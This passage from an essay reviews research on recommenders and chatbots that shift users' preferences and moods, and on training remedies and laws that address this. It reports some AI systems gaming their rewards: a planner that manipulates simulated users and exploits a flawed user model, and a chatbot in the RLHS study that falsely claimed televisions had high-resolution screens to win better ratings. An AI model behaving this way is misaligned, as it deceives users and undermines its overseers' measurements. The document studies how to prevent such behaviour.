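In their 2022 work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues wanted developers to know how a new recommender would change its users before anyone used it. Their method needs only ordinary records of which items a service offered and which ones people chose:

1. A model reads a user's history and estimates the user's current preferences.
2. A fixed rule turns those preferences into a chance of choosing each item on offer. Training adjusts the model until its predicted choices match the recorded ones.
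3. To try out a new recommender, the developer lets it offer items to the model, draws a simulated choice, adds both to the history and starts again.

After enough rounds, the simulated histories show where people's preferences would go.

The developer then has to decide which changes are acceptable. Instead of defining bad changes, Carroll and colleagues list a few that they trust, which they call "safe shifts". One is no change at all. Another is "natural" change, which they approximate by how preferences would develop if the recommender chose items at random. At each step they calculate

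value of the chosen item to the user as the recommender has shaped them − value of the same item to the user after a safe shift

and add up the differences. A recommender does well on this measure if the things people choose would also have appealed to the people they would otherwise have become. To train a recommender that stays close to the safe shifts, the researchers reward it equally for engagement as judged by the user's current preferences, first preferences and natural preferences.

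They tested this on simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. Users chose more predictably in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could gain by shifting their preferences there. The table shows the results for recommenders trained directly on these users.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by first preferences | Value by natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
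| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planner, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planner, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced the planner's engagement by 30 percent. A video company that works for gains of a tenth of a percent in watch time would consider that a large loss, though Carroll and colleagues call it slight. The penalized planner's high total is also unsurprising, because the planner was trained to raise that total.

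In a harder test, the recommenders trained on the learned model of users instead of the users themselves, as they would have to in practice. The penalized planner's true total was 15.52 and the unpenalized planner's was 3.36. The learned model's estimates ranked the two correctly, but the estimate for the unpenalized planner was 7.17, more than twice the true figure. So the forecast was least accurate for the recommender it was most important to detect, probably because that planner had learned to exploit the model's mistakes. A developer could use such a forecast to compare two recommenders, but should be wary of using it to decide whether either is safe.

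These 2022 results come from ten-step simulations, in a setting the researchers chose because a planner would manipulate people there. The method also needs the rule in the second step, which nobody knows for real users, though a moderately wrong rule worsened the results only slightly in simulation.

### The natural course of a low mood

A penalty on all change would penalize a chatbot for helping someone who is depressed. Measuring change against the natural course of the mood seems better, since many low moods lift by themselves, but penalizing any distance from that course also fails. Suppose a person four points below baseline would recover on their own by half a point a month. After four months they would be two points below. A helpful chatbot might bring them to one point below by then, and a harmful one might hold them at three. Both results are one point from the natural course,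 so they would receive the same penalty.

A one-sided penalty would apply only when a user's mood is worse than its natural course. That works for depression, but it would work in general only if a more pleasant mood were always better. The penalty would not have applied to the euphoric man whose case Shah and Morrin describe.

Carroll and colleagues' measure has a different weakness, because it judges content by what the person would have wanted. Someone who is depressed may want gloomy conversation now and still want it as the illness takes its natural course, so judging by either set of preferences would favour it. In their later paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what to aim for from a user called Charlie. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought while the chatbot is learning, it is likely to encourage them, even if he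 would later have questioned them. They also note that influencing the user may be the purpose of a therapy chatbot.

Once a person starts using the chatbot, no one can observe how their mood would have changed without it. A randomized waiting group gives an average, but if half of the group recovers quickly and half doesn't recover at all, the average describes neither half. The most defensible training objective would probably penalize the chatbot when its users recover more slowly than the waiting group, with separate comparisons for each level of initial symptom severity. It would miss harm to a few people within each level, and it would need trial data before training could start.

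### Taking away the reason to plan

Shortening the optimization horizon is much simpler. In the 2022 simulation, when neither system had a penalty, the one-step recommender scored a higher total than the planner, 9.69 against 6.33. But it still shifted users' preferences, and a system with a short horizon doesn't account for delayed harm any more than for delayed gains. Carroll and colleagues add that it is often hard to tell whether a system really optimizes over a short horizon.

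The Pinterest system that Wang and colleagues built ranks each item by a weighted sum of predictions, some about immediate engagement and some about behaviour linked to later use. Predictions of unwanted outcomes get negative weights. The team chose weights that raised retention while keeping immediate engagement steady. A company could add a negatively weighted prediction that the user will feel worse tomorrow, if it had the data to train one.

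Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, keep the long horizon but remove one source of reward. They call part of the world "delicate" if a reward for it is hard to write down and deliberately changing it can easily do harm. A user's preferences are their main example, and moods seem to qualify too. The system gets credit only for effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part. To score an action, the developer works out the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would under some default action.

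In their example, a robot is trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way earns only 1 point, because the ice cream melts before the robot arrives. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary planner pushes the person in and takes the short way. Under the path-specific objective, the robot's score for the short way assumes that the person is still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the robot goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way, because it still adapts to changes that it had no reason to cause.

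For the invented chatbot from the earlier sections, the reward was highest when the user's mood was one point above baseline, so a planner could increase its reward by raising its fixed tone from 0.5 to 1. If the developer instead calculates the reward from the mood the user would have had with the tone left at 0.5, every tone earns the same 0.75 at the resting point, and changing the tone doesn't increase the reward. But comforting the user doesn't increase it either, unless the reward includes something other than mood. This method also doesn't remove the shift that comes from mirroring. With g = 1, the user's mood still settles at 0.5 instead of 0.25, because planning didn't cause that shift.

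Farquhar and colleagues found a similar limit in a test that reused the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues. They treated readers' interests as delicate and readers' loyalty as something the recommender could try to influence. Three ways of estimating the default all slowed the drift in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15 percent to the training time. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, slowed the drift at first but led to more drift in the end. Interests still drifted under every method, and drifted somewhat even when the recommender chose at random, because the simulated readers grew more interested in whatever they saw.

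The approach is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. The researchers compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They say that an example can show a state is unstable, but that proving stability is hard. The evidence on mood is mixed. Moods fade within hours, which suggests stability, but if the reply that best comforts a sad person also tends to keep them sad, a chatbot would prolong their sadness even without aiming to.

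There is also a practical problem, because no experiment can fully separate the reward that comes through a user's mood from the reward that doesn't over more than one step. Developers would have to calculate the split in a simulation, which again requires knowing how real users' feelings change.

### Asking people later

Developers could instead keep using user ratings but collect them after users have seen the consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and courses. They argue that a rating given right after a conversation depends on what the customer expects to happen, and that the chatbot can raise those expectations without improving the result. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of customers' choices fell. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had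 high-resolution screens when none did.

In Liang and colleagues' alternative, another language model simulates what happens after the purchase, and only then does the simulated customer rate the chatbot. The simulation doesn't include the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by making the future sound better. The researchers then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained in the two ways.

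| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots look equally good in the first row alone. Taken together, the rows are strong evidence that delayed judgement can correct false promises, at least when the outcome is a plain fact about a product.

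This approach is harder to apply to feelings. What a chatbot says about a television doesn't change its screen, but a conversation about a breakup directly affects the person who will later judge it. A simulation that leaves out the conversation misses this effect. If the simulation includes it, the later judgement may come from someone the chatbot has changed, which is the weakness of the final-reward notion of alignment. Delay helps most when the influence fades before the user is asked for a judgement, so it suits changes in mood better than changes in baseline.

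Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected delayed judgements from real people. Eight participants used a browser extension to rate conversations with chatbots when they ended. When the extension later detected a related event, such as an email confirming a booking, it prompted them to say whether they would change the rating. Over two weeks it recorded 182 conversations and 71 follow-ups. Trust ratings changed more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.045), mostly downward, and participants attributed this to checking the facts or revisiting their options. With eight people and six qualities to rate, that result could still be due to chance. The method also depends on an event that marks the outcome. Relationship advice was one of the study's nine topics, but consoling someone well produces no such event for the extension to detect.

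Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want companies to offer at least one mode that users can choose and that developers train for long-term well-being. They give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but over several weeks it can put off an honest look at the situation, and no rating of a single reply would ever count against it. They describe three kinds of training signal that could:

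- features of a single reply that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty, which are the cheapest to score;
- a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out;
- comparisons between whole histories by how they ended, for example in regret or in clarity, which cost the most.

The signals that are easiest to collect are also the easiest to get wrong. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes using short-term changes in a user's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others as stand-ins for later flourishing. A flattering chatbot could probably raise all three by the end of a conversation. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants felt well understood by a chatbot and then became less satisfied with the people around them.

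Anderson and colleagues answer several objections to their plan. One is that follow-up surveys are noisy and intrusive. They reply that companies already train on engagement, which also shapes people's lives, and that surveys should be voluntary and collect little data. Another is that the plan is paternalistic. They reply that users would choose the mode, see reasons when the chatbot disagrees, and be able to overrule it. Both replies are reasonable, but the second overlooks that people who want constant reassurance are the least likely to switch on a mode that withholds it.

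The noise matters less if developers use late ratings to choose between whole versions of a chatbot instead of scoring single replies. A company would need roughly 4,400 people on each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations in well-being, which is about the size of the benefit from leaving Facebook. That is few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Waiting a month to survey them would also let the early appeal of a very warm chatbot wear off. The survey should ask how people have been feeling away from the chatbot, because asking how much they like it would favour the version that made them easiest to please.

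### Rewarding progress on the problem

A developer can also reward a chatbot for helping to solve the problem that made someone feel bad. Feng and colleagues did this for bookings by rewarding completed tasks, but progress on a personal problem is much harder to check.

Some newer methods judge a reply by looking several turns ahead. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simulated user with a hidden mental state. To score a reply, the program resets the simulated user to its state just before that reply, plays the conversation forward for a few turns and measures how much the user has improved. It also scores soothing and guidance separately and weights them according to the user's current preference.

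The weighting could bring back the original problem, because a chatbot that has taught a user to want soothing would keep getting a higher reward for providing it. Suppose a soothing reply improves the user's emotional score by 3 points and their guidance score by 0, while a more challenging reply improves them by 1 and 4. If the user weights the emotional score at 0.8 and the guidance score at 0.2, the soothing reply gets a reward of 2.4 and the challenging reply gets 1.6. With equal weights, the challenging reply would get the higher reward, 2.5 compared with 1.5.

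*EmoLLM* (2026) likewise rewards a chatbot based on how it predicts a simulated user's emotions will change over a whole conversation. Both methods can catch a reply that feels good now but backfires five turns later, though they can't detect harm that appears a month later. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for the models that score replies in counselling, notes that little research has checked whether such models capture the long-term goals of therapy.

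To reward real progress, developers would have to ask users some weeks later whether they had, for example, called a friend or gone back to work. That would be a better target than pleasant feelings, and harder to reach through flattery. But some troubles, such as bereavement, have no solution. A chatbot rewarded only for solving problems might handle them badly, because its training would not reward keeping a sad person company.

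Work on training language models for lasting benefit has so far mostly targeted the model's behaviour rather than outcomes in users' lives. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) rewards beneficial traits and reports that the better behaviour carries over to other tasks. Denton and colleagues, writing in November 2026, say that evidence about users' long-term well-being usually arrives after a model has been developed and rarely informs its objectives. They attribute this to the cost of following people for months and the difficulty of tracing a change in someone's life to a particular model behaviour. The best quantitative evidence on training for delayed outcomes therefore still comes from research on people shopping for televisions.

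### What developers and laws require

Developers have begun to name emotional reliance as something to avoid. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Ordinary conversations contain few examples to test with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the company's estimate that 0.03 percent of messages show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about three. Testers therefore have to write or select the difficult conversations themselves, and may miss forms of reliance that nobody has thought of.

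Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company uses in training, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Claude is also meant to give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The reflection standard makes delayed judgement a written principle, but the model has to guess what the person would think. After a year of conversations, even a good guess may describe a person whom those conversations helped to form. Neither policy limits how far users' moods may shift. Anderson and colleagues propose that companies publish what each mode of a chatbot optimizes, so that outsiders can compare its behaviour with the stated aim.

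Two state laws on AI companions focus on crises and on reminding users that they are talking to a machine, and neither restricts what a developer may reward in training. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer them to crisis services. Operators must also remind users at least every three hours during long conversations that the companion is not human. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also suggest a break at least every three hours. California's legislators dropped an earlier provision against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged.

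The draft rules that China's internet regulator published for comment in December 2025 went further. They would require providers of humanlike chatbots to assess users' emotions and how dependent they are, and to intervene when they find extreme emotions or addiction. They would also forbid providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. That last rule is unusual because it addresses the objective directly, but a company that trains its chatbot to encourage return visits could truthfully say that dependence was never its goal.

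By contrast, the EU's AI Act has since February 2025 banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover an AI companion that someone uses at home. The European Commission also reads it as covering only inferences from faces, voices and other bodily data, which excludes chatbots that work from typed text.

A duty to detect emotion makes the first of the four conditions compulsory. It can still protect people, because a chatbot has to recognize despair before it can refer someone to help. But a company could also use its estimates of users' emotions to learn which moods keep people talking. A regulator could allow companies to use these estimates for safety but not in rewards or rankings. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) proposes a broader law that would require companies to decouple emotional support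 from time spent, message volume and return visits. Inspectors enforcing either rule would need to see the rewards a company trains on, because chatbots trained on different rewards can give the same gentle reply.
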